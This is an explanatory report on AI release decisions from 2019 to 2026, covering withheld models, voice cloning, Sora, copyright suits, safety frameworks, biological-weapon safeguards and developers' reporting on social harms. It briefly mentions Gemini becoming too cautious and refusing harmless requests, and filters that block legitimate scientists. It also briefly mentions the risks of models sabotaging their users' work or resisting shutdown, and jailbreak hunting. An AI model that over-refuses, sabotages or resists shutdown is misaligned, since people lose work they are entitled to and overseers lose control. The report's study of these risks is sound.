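DALL·E 2 had also influenced the decision. Roose reported that some OpenAI executives, including Sam Altman, had found DALL·E 2's safeguards heavy-handed, and that the company restricted ChatGPT less.

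Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but withheld it, later saying it did so to conduct safety research. CSET examined language-model releases as costly signals and interpreted the delay as a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a large opportunity, since ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within about two months. However, Anthropic could not have known that in advance, and it was more concerned about a race between developers than about false answers. It released Claude in March 2023, when withholding it could no longer prevent the race.

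Meta's caution lasted a few months. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) linked the company's silence about generative AI products to Galactica's failure. When Meta released the language model Llama in February, it made researchers apply for the weights, which LeCun said was because of the abuse over Galactica. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for commercial use. Meta never restored the Galactica demonstration, although Pineau said a year later that people still asked her for the model.

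### Voice cloning

A cloned voice can trick a specific person into sending money, so it is closer to a security threat than most false text is. Large developers were more careful with voice cloning. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a speaker from a two-second recording. Meta published a paper and samples but withheld the model and code, citing the risk of misuse. It also described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's speech from real recordings.

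OpenAI's Voice Engine could imitate a person's voice from 15 seconds of recorded speech. The company developed it in late 2022 and revealed it in March 2024, but gave it only to a few partners, including an education company and a hospital group helping patients who had lost their speech. Partners had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI said the risks of imitating voices were "especially top of mind in an election year", and urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers.

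Meanwhile, other companies sold voice cloning, including ElevenLabs, Resemble AI, Descript and PlayHT. Within weeks of ElevenLabs opening its service in January 2023, users of the message board 4chan had used it to fake recordings of celebrities reading hateful texts. The company then limited cloning to paying users so that it could identify abusers. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. A magician had made the recording with ElevenLabs' software for a political consultant.

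OpenAI announced Voice Engine and restricted access to it two months after that call, so the timing fits its stated reason. But its partners had begun testing the model in late 2023, before the call, so the call cannot have prompted that arrangement. The restriction meant giving up some sales in a growing market, but OpenAI still used the same technology for ChatGPT's ready-made voices. Meta gave up almost nothing by withholding a research model. Both companies also had reputations to protect, and fear of a scandal would have led them to the same choice as concern for victims.

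Meta has not released Voicebox, but in late 2023 it put a successor, Audiobox, online as a demonstration, with a hidden watermark in the audio. A year after revealing Voice Engine, OpenAI still had not opened it to the public. The two companies' restraint probably prevented few scams, because ElevenLabs was selling voice cloning for a few dollars a month.

### Sora and the 2024 elections

In February 2024, OpenAI showed Sora, which makes video from written descriptions. It gave access to red-teamers, including specialists in misinformation, and to some artists and film-makers. In March, Murati told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI would not release anything it was not confident about when it came to elections. Sora went on sale in the United States on 9 December, five weeks after the presidential election.

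OpenAI never announced that it was waiting for the vote, though that date suggests it was. In October its product chief, Kevin Weil, gave three reasons for the delay: the model needed work, the company had to get safety and impersonation right, and it needed more computing power. The need for computing power is a strong alternative explanation, since video takes far more computing than text. OpenAI did fall behind competitors, including Runway in New York and Kuaishou in China, which offered video generators during the campaign. Fear of election misinformation probably contributed to a delay of some months, but no public evidence shows that Sora would otherwise have been ready before November.

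When OpenAI launched Sora, it let only a small group of users upload pictures of people. It kept a similar limit when it opened Sora 2 by invitation in 2025, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*.

### Italy's block and Gemini's pause

Unlike critics of ChatGPT's false answers, Italy's data protection authority had the power to stop the service, and it used that power on privacy grounds. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. It also cited false statements about real people. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

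Service resumed on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it trained its models and offered Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data. OpenAI said it could not correct false information about people, but they could ask it to delete that information. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI did not retrain the model. The cause is clear, because the company acted within a day of a legal order and lost a national market for four weeks. The order briefly led to withdrawal, the highest level of response, over a diffuse harm, but its lasting results were notices, forms and age checks.

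Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on 22 February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature, after users posted its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943. Image generators had long shown chief executives and lawyers as white men, and developers had adjusted them in response to complaints. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the fault and added that the model had also become too cautious, refusing some harmless requests.

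Google expected to restore pictures of people within weeks, but it took six months. The feature returned in late August with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users in English. Google said it had improved the product and tested it more. It blocked realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. Google had paused the feature quickly and admitted a specific error, so the link between the complaints and the pause is very strong. The pause also left Google without a heavily promoted feature while rivals kept theirs. But embarrassment explains the pause at least as well as concern about harm does. Conservatives accused the company of political bias, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were unacceptable.

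### Lawsuits and strikes over creative work

Artists, authors and publishers argued that developers had copied their work without permission to train models that would compete with them. The early lawsuits were against most of the leading developers.

| Filed | Who sued | Developers sued |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, artists | Stability AI, Midjourney |
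| January and February 2023 | Getty Images, in Britain and the United States | Stability AI |
| June 2023 | Mona Awad and Paul Tremblay, novelists | OpenAI |
| July 2023 | Sarah Silverman, comedian, and two other authors | OpenAI, Meta |
| September 2023 | The Authors Guild, with John Grisham and others | OpenAI |
| October 2023 | Universal Music and other music publishers | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | *The New York Times* | OpenAI, Microsoft |

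None of these suits visibly delayed a model. Meta published Llama 2 eleven days after Silverman sued, and Stability AI released its next major image model, SDXL, six months after the artists sued. But Meta became less open about its data. It had listed the sources for the first Llama, including a collection of pirated books, but for Llama 2 it mentioned only publicly available material. Lawsuits and competition are both obvious reasons to disclose less.

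In December 2022, before the suits but after months of protest by artists, Stability AI agreed to let artists remove their work from the training data of a future version of its image model. OpenAI followed in autumn 2023 with DALL·E 3, which declined requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Creators could also ask OpenAI to leave their images out of future training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the training images as a mix of "publicly available and licensed sources". Opt-outs place little burden on developers, because few creators know about them and they do not change models that already exist.

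Licences for publishers' work cost more. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press in July 2023, the German publisher Axel Springer that December and News Corp in May 2024. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Large copyright settlements came only later, but the threat of lawsuits already gave publishers bargaining power. OpenAI also wanted recent news for ChatGPT's answers, however, and might have paid for some of it without that threat.

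Google's delay of MusicLM, which makes music from written descriptions, is the best example of concern about copying holding back a model, and it did not involve a lawsuit against Google. In January 2023 Google's researchers described the model and said they had no plans to release it. They had found that about 1% of its output closely matched pieces in the training data. They measured this risk before release, as engineers can with many security threats, but the delay lasted less than four months. In May, Google opened a trial version that declined requests for particular artists. It did so on the day of its annual developer conference, when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

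Hollywood's writers went on strike from May to September 2023, and its actors from July to November, over pay and AI. The writers' contract prevents studios from treating AI text as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. The actors' contract requires consent and payment for digital copies of a performer. Both contracts bind the studios, which had lost months of production, but not the companies that build the models. OpenAI unveiled Sora three months after the actors' strike ended.

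## Safety frameworks and the risks that can stop a release, 2023 to early 2026

Until 2023, AI developers mostly decided on each release as it came up, which is one reason companies with similar models made such different choices. Then the largest developers began to publish safety frameworks, in which a company lists in advance the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the steps it must take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

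Safety frameworks turn some warnings into rules that a company has to follow when its model reaches a capability threshold, unless it openly changes its own policy. When no framework covers a harm, the company weighs warnings about it against everything else it wants from a launch.

### From a test to a release decision

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets out the sequence most clearly. Staff first run automated tests of the model's abilities. They test a variant that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. For biological weapons, the tests cover every stage from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI treats each score as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its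 release.

A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group uses scores set beforehand as a guide but can depart from them, and it can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside experts' opinions.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the harm could occur under the planned release, the safeguard against each, and how well that safeguard works. The group can recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other terms for it. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can overrule the group, and a committee of the board oversees both.

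The framework has two thresholds for each danger. At "High", a model significantly increases a danger that already exists, and OpenAI must have safeguards before release. A model is High for cyberattacks if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". At "Critical", a model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

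The High cyber threshold first affected a release in February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having reached it. OpenAI did this without definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack. It gave paying ChatGPT users the model immediately but delayed full access through the API.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the document, pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards a Critical model would need. The framework required the company to halt development until it had decided. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, to Astra.

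### Which harms count

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's 2025 framework. "Yes" means the company treats the harm as a separate category.

| Harm | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (April 2026) | xAI (2025) |
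|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Not separately |
| Manipulation | No | No, removed in 2025 | Yes, exploratory | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Job losses | No | No | No | No | No |
| Copying of creative work | No | No | No | No | No |

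Meta and xAI also cover loss of control, the danger that humans can no longer direct a model or shut it down. Anthropic has a related category for models that might sabotage the work of people who rely on them.

The frameworks do not list everything that can stop a release. Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company withheld Mythos Preview because of the risk of them. But the bottom three rows are very uniform, partly because of how the companies define the harms their frameworks cover. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophes, such as threats to human existence. The company handles other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social effects.

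A rough check against OpenAI's criteria suggests that the difficulty of measuring harms before release doesn't fully explain why some are missing. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Job losses could meet most of these criteria. If AI put five million people out of work for a year, and each lost $60,000 in wages, the damage would be $300 billion. Developers can also test how well a model does paid work. But jobs disappear over months or years, and governments can support people who lose them, so job losses most clearly fail the last criterion.

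Copying can also be measured, as Google's researchers had shown with MusicLM. But a court can order a developer to pay for copied work, so the harm is easier to remedy than that of an epidemic. Misinformation fits the explanation better, because surveys like those about GPT-2 measure belief rather than damage to a country.

Three of the five companies track self-improvement even though it is very hard to measure, which suggests that ease of measurement doesn't by itself determine which risks companies track. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI research has doubled, or is expected to double, the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. To apply it, the company has to estimate what progress would have been without AI and how much of the difference AI caused. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out a lower threshold for AI research took judgements "more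 subjective than we would like". It reworded the doubling threshold in April and July 2026, and admitted in July that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic had concluded in a report dated one day earlier that its newest model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. They also show how much the threshold depends on forecasts. Anthropic could barely measure this danger but kept it on its list because it considered the danger grave enough.

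### Persuasion leaves one framework and manipulation enters another

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked one diffuse harm, persuasion, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. It barred the release of any model that still rated high for any of these risks after safeguards. In one of OpenAI's persuasion tests, people compared a model's arguments with arguments from a Reddit forum where users ask others to argue them out of their views. By late 2024, OpenAI's best models were beating about four in five of the human writers, and the company rated them medium, which allowed release.

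The category affected one product, OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. In February 2025 OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT but kept the model behind it out of the API while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. OpenAI thought this model was too slow and expensive for mass disinformation, so the precaution was modest. Still, developers who wanted to build on the model had to wait, so the case counts as restricted release, the fourth level of response.

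Two months later OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that the problem needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and did not fit the framework's criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It did not say that it was unable to measure persuasion. Instead of the framework, it would rely on a ban on using its products for political campaigning, investigations of influence operations, and support for labels that record where a picture or video came from. In June it opened deep research models to API customers, but did not link this to the change.

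Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented the update as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. OpenAI had a reasonable answer to part of this criticism, which is that someone can run fake accounts with a model that writes only moderately well. A threshold for exceptional persuasiveness would therefore miss most of the harm, whereas monitoring for suspicious accounts might catch it. But monitoring after release can replace a rule about release only if it works, and the update removed the point at which OpenAI would have had to show that it did.

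That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework. It defined the danger as models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). This category is narrower than misinformation because it requires a person with a bad purpose, a particular setting and a large effect. These requirements make a diffuse harm more like a security threat.

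It also makes the harm easier to test. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers record participants' beliefs, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets no AI, one talks to a model without explicit instructions to steer them, and one talks to a model with such instructions. The researchers then measure whether beliefs and behaviour have changed. Comparing the groups shows how well the model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. The experiments have the same limit as the GPT-2 surveys, and Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. There is no public sign that the threshold has delayed a model.

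A lack of tests cannot explain why OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, because Google DeepMind could run much the same experiments and made the opposite decision within five months. The companies disagreed about whether persuasion could do enough damage to belong in a safety framework and whether a developer should deal with it before release. The EU's code of practice for AI developers may also have influenced Google DeepMind, since it had named harmful manipulation as a risk two months before the company's decision.

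To meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which again lists harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, as a risk. The framework sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, because OpenAI's approach to it "remains exploratory". OpenAI still prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand.

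### Biological weapons and the burden of proof

Biology was the first subject on which the frameworks visibly changed major releases. In February 2025, shortly before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a controlled trial suggested that the model might help terrorists make biological weapons. *Time* magazine later reported that Anthropic reviewed the results and held the model for ten days until it was satisfied. Anthropic's report on the model said that Claude had helped participants somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic released the model with its ordinary safeguards and warned that the next one might well need stronger ones.

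Anthropic next tested Claude Opus 4, again asking small groups of people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use such a weapon. Nobody could say with confidence whether better scores on a written plan meant that Opus 4 had reached that threshold.

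Since October 2024, Anthropic's rules had required the company to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. It had done so for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, while stating that it had not established that the model needed them.

The safeguards addressed misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Filters checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material on weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. To prevent theft, the company limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice.

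Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. This reasoning is plausible for biological weapons, but changing a standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion.

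OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and carry out tasks, as High for biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the step a precaution. OpenAI released the product with extra filters, closer monitoring and the threat of account bans. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August.

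These were changes to safeguards, the third level of response, and the frameworks probably caused them. Both companies had published the relevant thresholds before they trained the models, so they did not write the rules to fit the launches. The filters also used computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate scientists. Anthropic staff credit the policy with getting the filters built, because the work required many departments with other priorities. Publicity may also have been a motive, as it may have been with GPT-2, but it does not explain months of work on filters that customers disliked.

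No one knows whether the filters prevented an attack. By February 2026, Anthropic had studied the risk from such models for nine more months, including in a large randomised trial, and still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

When OpenAI and Anthropic could not show that a model was safe on biology, they added safeguards. OpenAI was also uncertain about manipulation, but it set no threshold because it regarded the science as immature. The number of deaths that biological misuse could cause justifies some of this difference, but not all of it, because a developer could set a provisional threshold for manipulation with a mild response, such as a slower launch before an election.

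### Allowances for rivals

A framework binds only the company that wrote it, so a careful company may lose customers to a careless one without making anybody safer. To address this, OpenAI's framework lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, stay more protective than the rival, and publicly acknowledge the change.

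The duty to stay more protective sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that minimum may be low. Suppose that OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival with an equally capable model blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective, if it judged that this would leave the world hardly worse off, and no outsider has to agree with that judgement. In ordinary reviews, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are good enough.

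### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without sufficient safeguards. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, including in response to less careful competitors, but many readers took the promise to be firm.

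Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to take the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If one stopped to build protections while others carried on, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone.

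The change responded to a practical problem. At the next level, the old rules seemed to require security against spies from the most capable states. Defenders of the change thought Anthropic could not achieve that within two years without halting development, perhaps for a long time. They also expected to spend years unable to prove a model either safe or dangerous, as had happened with Opus 4. They argued that if Anthropic paused alone without such proof, it would seem to be crying wolf and would not persuade governments to act.

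Some commitments remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that can dramatically speed up research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks others already pose, its board and an independent trust must approve.

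Critics objected that the policy was never a real promise if the company could rewrite it when it became expensive. Employees had told outsiders for years that the policy bound Anthropic, and some people had reportedly chosen jobs partly because they believed this. Others pointed out that the people who approved the change stood to become very rich when the company went public. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind models' capabilities. He also warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that caused alarm.

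Defenders replied that the policy was always an experiment meant to produce habits and ideas that governments could turn into law. They also argued that rigid promises push staff to satisfy the wording instead of doing more useful work. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this was right.

The argument about rivals is sound up to a point, since one company's pause cannot stop the others. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and invoked an exception if that situation did arise, as OpenAI's clause allows, and it would then have had to justify the exception in a specific case. Its remaining commitment to delay when it is in the lead is also narrow, because a company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence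 that no rival is about to catch up.

The change came during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Some reports linked the two, but work on the new policy had begun about a year earlier, which makes a link less likely. A competitive motive is harder to separate from the company's stated reason, because its safety argument is about what happens to a developer that falls behind.

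Even without the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026).

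## What developers reported about social effects and jobs, 2018 to 2026

No company's safety framework makes a release depend on bias, carbon emissions or lost jobs. Developers study these effects by choice or because a law requires it, and they usually publish the results in the system card or technical report that accompanies a model. These documents are the best public record of what a company had studied when it made its release decision, although companies also run tests they do not publish.

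*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares the release reports of 186 models, dating from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025, with 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders. It also draws on interviews with ten people who build or evaluate models.

### What the release reports covered

The team looked for seven kinds of social effect and scored how fully a report covered each kind. A report scored 0 on a category it did not cover, 1 for a vague remark, such as that the developer checks for bias, and 2 for a concrete result, such as a score on a named test. It scored 3 if it gave enough detail to show how the developer ran the test. For energy and money, naming the chips and the hours of training was enough for a 1, since outsiders can estimate energy use and spending from these details. Pairs of readers independently scored 390 items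 and agreed exactly on 85%.

The table gives the share of release reports that scored at least 1 in each category and the number of outside results the team found. The team counted outside results separately for each model tested.

| Category | Release reports that covered it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs of building and running the model | 46% | 164 |
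| Energy use and carbon emissions | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

The last row covers the workers, often poorly paid contractors, who label training data and review disturbing material so that a model can learn to avoid it. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%) mentioned them. Outsiders published nothing the team could score, because only the developers know whom they hired and on what terms.

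Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, against 2.64 for outsiders' work. The scoring counted against developers because they got a 0 for every category they skipped, while outsiders seem to have been scored only on what they had tested. The study's figures imply that release reports average about 1.7 without the skipped categories, so those categories account for roughly half of the gap. The other half is a real difference in detail, which persisted in six of the seven categories after the team allowed for year, country and type of organisation. The seventh had no outside results to compare.

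Companies differed widely. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and the French company Mistral 0.32. xAI scored zero in every category for all three of its models. Anthropic published the first safety framework but averaged 0.51, slightly below the industry's 0.56, which suggests that a company can be diligent about catastrophes without being especially forthcoming about ordinary social effects. Anthropic reported on bias and offensive content but scored zero on emissions and on the treatment of data workers.

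Developers also reported less over time, most clearly on the environment. The average score for energy and emissions fell from 2.25 for the four models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 for the 11 models from the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues found a decline on bias too. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language model OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely in its latest release. But the evidence for a general decline on bias is weaker. The average bias score jumped to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, higher than in any quarter since early 2023, and each quarter has so few models that a handful of developers can change the average a lot.

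### Why developers left things out

An employee of a for-profit company told interviewers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another interviewee thought companies had stopped reporting on the environment because the subject had become touchy and they did not want to look bad. Others gave practical reasons, such as a lack of staff, a lack of good tests, and the time it takes to design new ones.

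The practical reasons cannot explain the decline in environmental reporting, because developers had published energy figures in 2022 and so knew how to do it. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the incentives changed. They are more sympathetic to developers on privacy and data workers, where they think reliable methods are missing. This is fair for privacy, since it is hard to prove that a model will never repeat someone's personal details. It is less convincing for data workers, because a company can find out what its contractors earn without a new kind of test.

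Interviewees said that offensive content got more attention than bias because it embarrasses companies and is easier to define and measure, at least once the tester has settled on a cultural setting. A university researcher said that firms focus on toxic output because, unlike bias and unequal performance, it fits the way they already manage corporate risk. A company employee said that offensive content gets "very intensive evaluation, especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic."

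An episode from July 2025 illustrates the second reason. After xAI loosened the filters on its chatbot Grok, users posted screenshots of it praising Hitler. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. One screenshot was enough to prove the fault. If a model rated job applications from one ethnic group 2% lower than equally good ones from another, no single answer would look wrong, and somebody would have to compare thousands of answers to notice the difference. Offensive output, like a security threat, is easier to act on largely because it happens at a particular moment and investigators can trace it to one product.

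Outside pressure has had some effect on disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a scorecard by academic researchers, reports that the previous edition prompted companies to prepare standard reports and disclose new information. Publishing a report is the second of the five levels of response. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition asked new questions and added companies.

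This evidence doesn't show whether a social test ever changed a release. Reuel and colleagues scored how much developers reported, not the quality of their tests or how they used the results. A developer could score 3 even if it ignored its findings, or 0 if it worked for months without publishing anything. Some results also came too late to affect the release. For example, OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model.

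The interviews are only suggestive evidence. The team found its interviewees through professional contacts, and only five of the ten worked at for-profit companies. Some of the researchers had also worked on models in the sample, which they disclosed.

### No matching count of security tests

Reuel and colleagues could not determine whether the same reports covered security threats more fully, because they left out subjects such as biological weapons. This also excluded the joint tests that developers run with the UK's AI Security Institute and METR. Nobody seems to have scored security testing across a similar number of release reports.

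Narrower comparisons cover tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 and found that all three lacked adequate examples of test questions and details of the exact testing conditions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight developers, some of which reported no biological tests. The most common tests were public question sets on which models soon scored so highly that experts could learn little from the results about the real danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists which biological, chemical and cyber tests companies had reported, but does not score them on the scale used for social effects.

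Stanford HAI comes closest to a side-by-side comparison of security tests and tests for social harms. It checked which of nine shared tests of responsible AI developers had reported for seven leading models released in 2025. The nine included tests of bias, hacking skill and knowledge useful for making weapons. Most results were missing, for security as well as for bias, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two tests. Nearly all of the same developers reported results on shared tests of general ability. Developers may still have tested the models for security, since companies mostly use their own security tests, which outsiders cannot compare.

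Expert grades don't show a clear divide between developers' handling of dangerous abilities and present harms either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for assessing dangerous abilities. They gave Anthropic a B− and the other two a C for handling present harms. Four of the nine companies failed on assessing dangerous abilities. The grades for present harms are only a rough guide because they also cover privacy, watermarks and military work.

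The largest developers probably report biological and cyber tests more fully than social ones, because their frameworks tie releases to the biological and cyber results. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, and it does not apply to developers without a framework.

### Warnings about jobs from the people selling the models

Reuel and colleagues also left out employment, since a model's effect on jobs depends on what employers do with it. Developers have still discussed jobs when releasing models. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 had a section on economic effects and acknowledged that the model might displace workers. Three days after the launch, OpenAI researchers and colleagues elsewhere published an estimate that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. This included tasks that the models could help workers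 do, so the estimate was not a forecast of unemployment.

The forecasts became much blunter in 2025. In May, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" this, and said that the technology's producers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming" (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that some kinds of job, such as customer support, would disappear altogether. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, rejected Amodei's forecast.

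Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei's tone had changed by May 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on what governments should do, Amodei denies wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and says he spoke up so that people could prepare. But he still sees "a decent possibility" that AI will cause large and lasting job losses whatever companies do.

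It is hard to tell how much concern such forecasts reflect. A company that issues them harms itself by alarming the public and inviting regulation, but it also advertises its product to every employer as able to do the work of junior staff. OpenAI's critics raised a similar suspicion about GPT-2, and in both cases the developers could have been motivated by both concern and marketing.

### What the companies did about it

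Most of what followed was research. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude. It also set up a programme to fund outside research on AI's economic effects. The Index's data are useful because nobody else has them, but they cover only one company's model and don't show who loses a job. Amodei concedes that governments have kinds of data that Anthropic lacks, and asks them to track job displacement more closely.

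OpenAI promised in September 2025 to certify ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030. That month it also published GDPval, a test in which experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. A developer can therefore measure something closely related to job loss before release. A high score on a hacking test can oblige OpenAI to add safeguards or delay release, but OpenAI advertised its GDPval result when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, saying the model had equalled or beaten the professionals in about 71% of comparisons.

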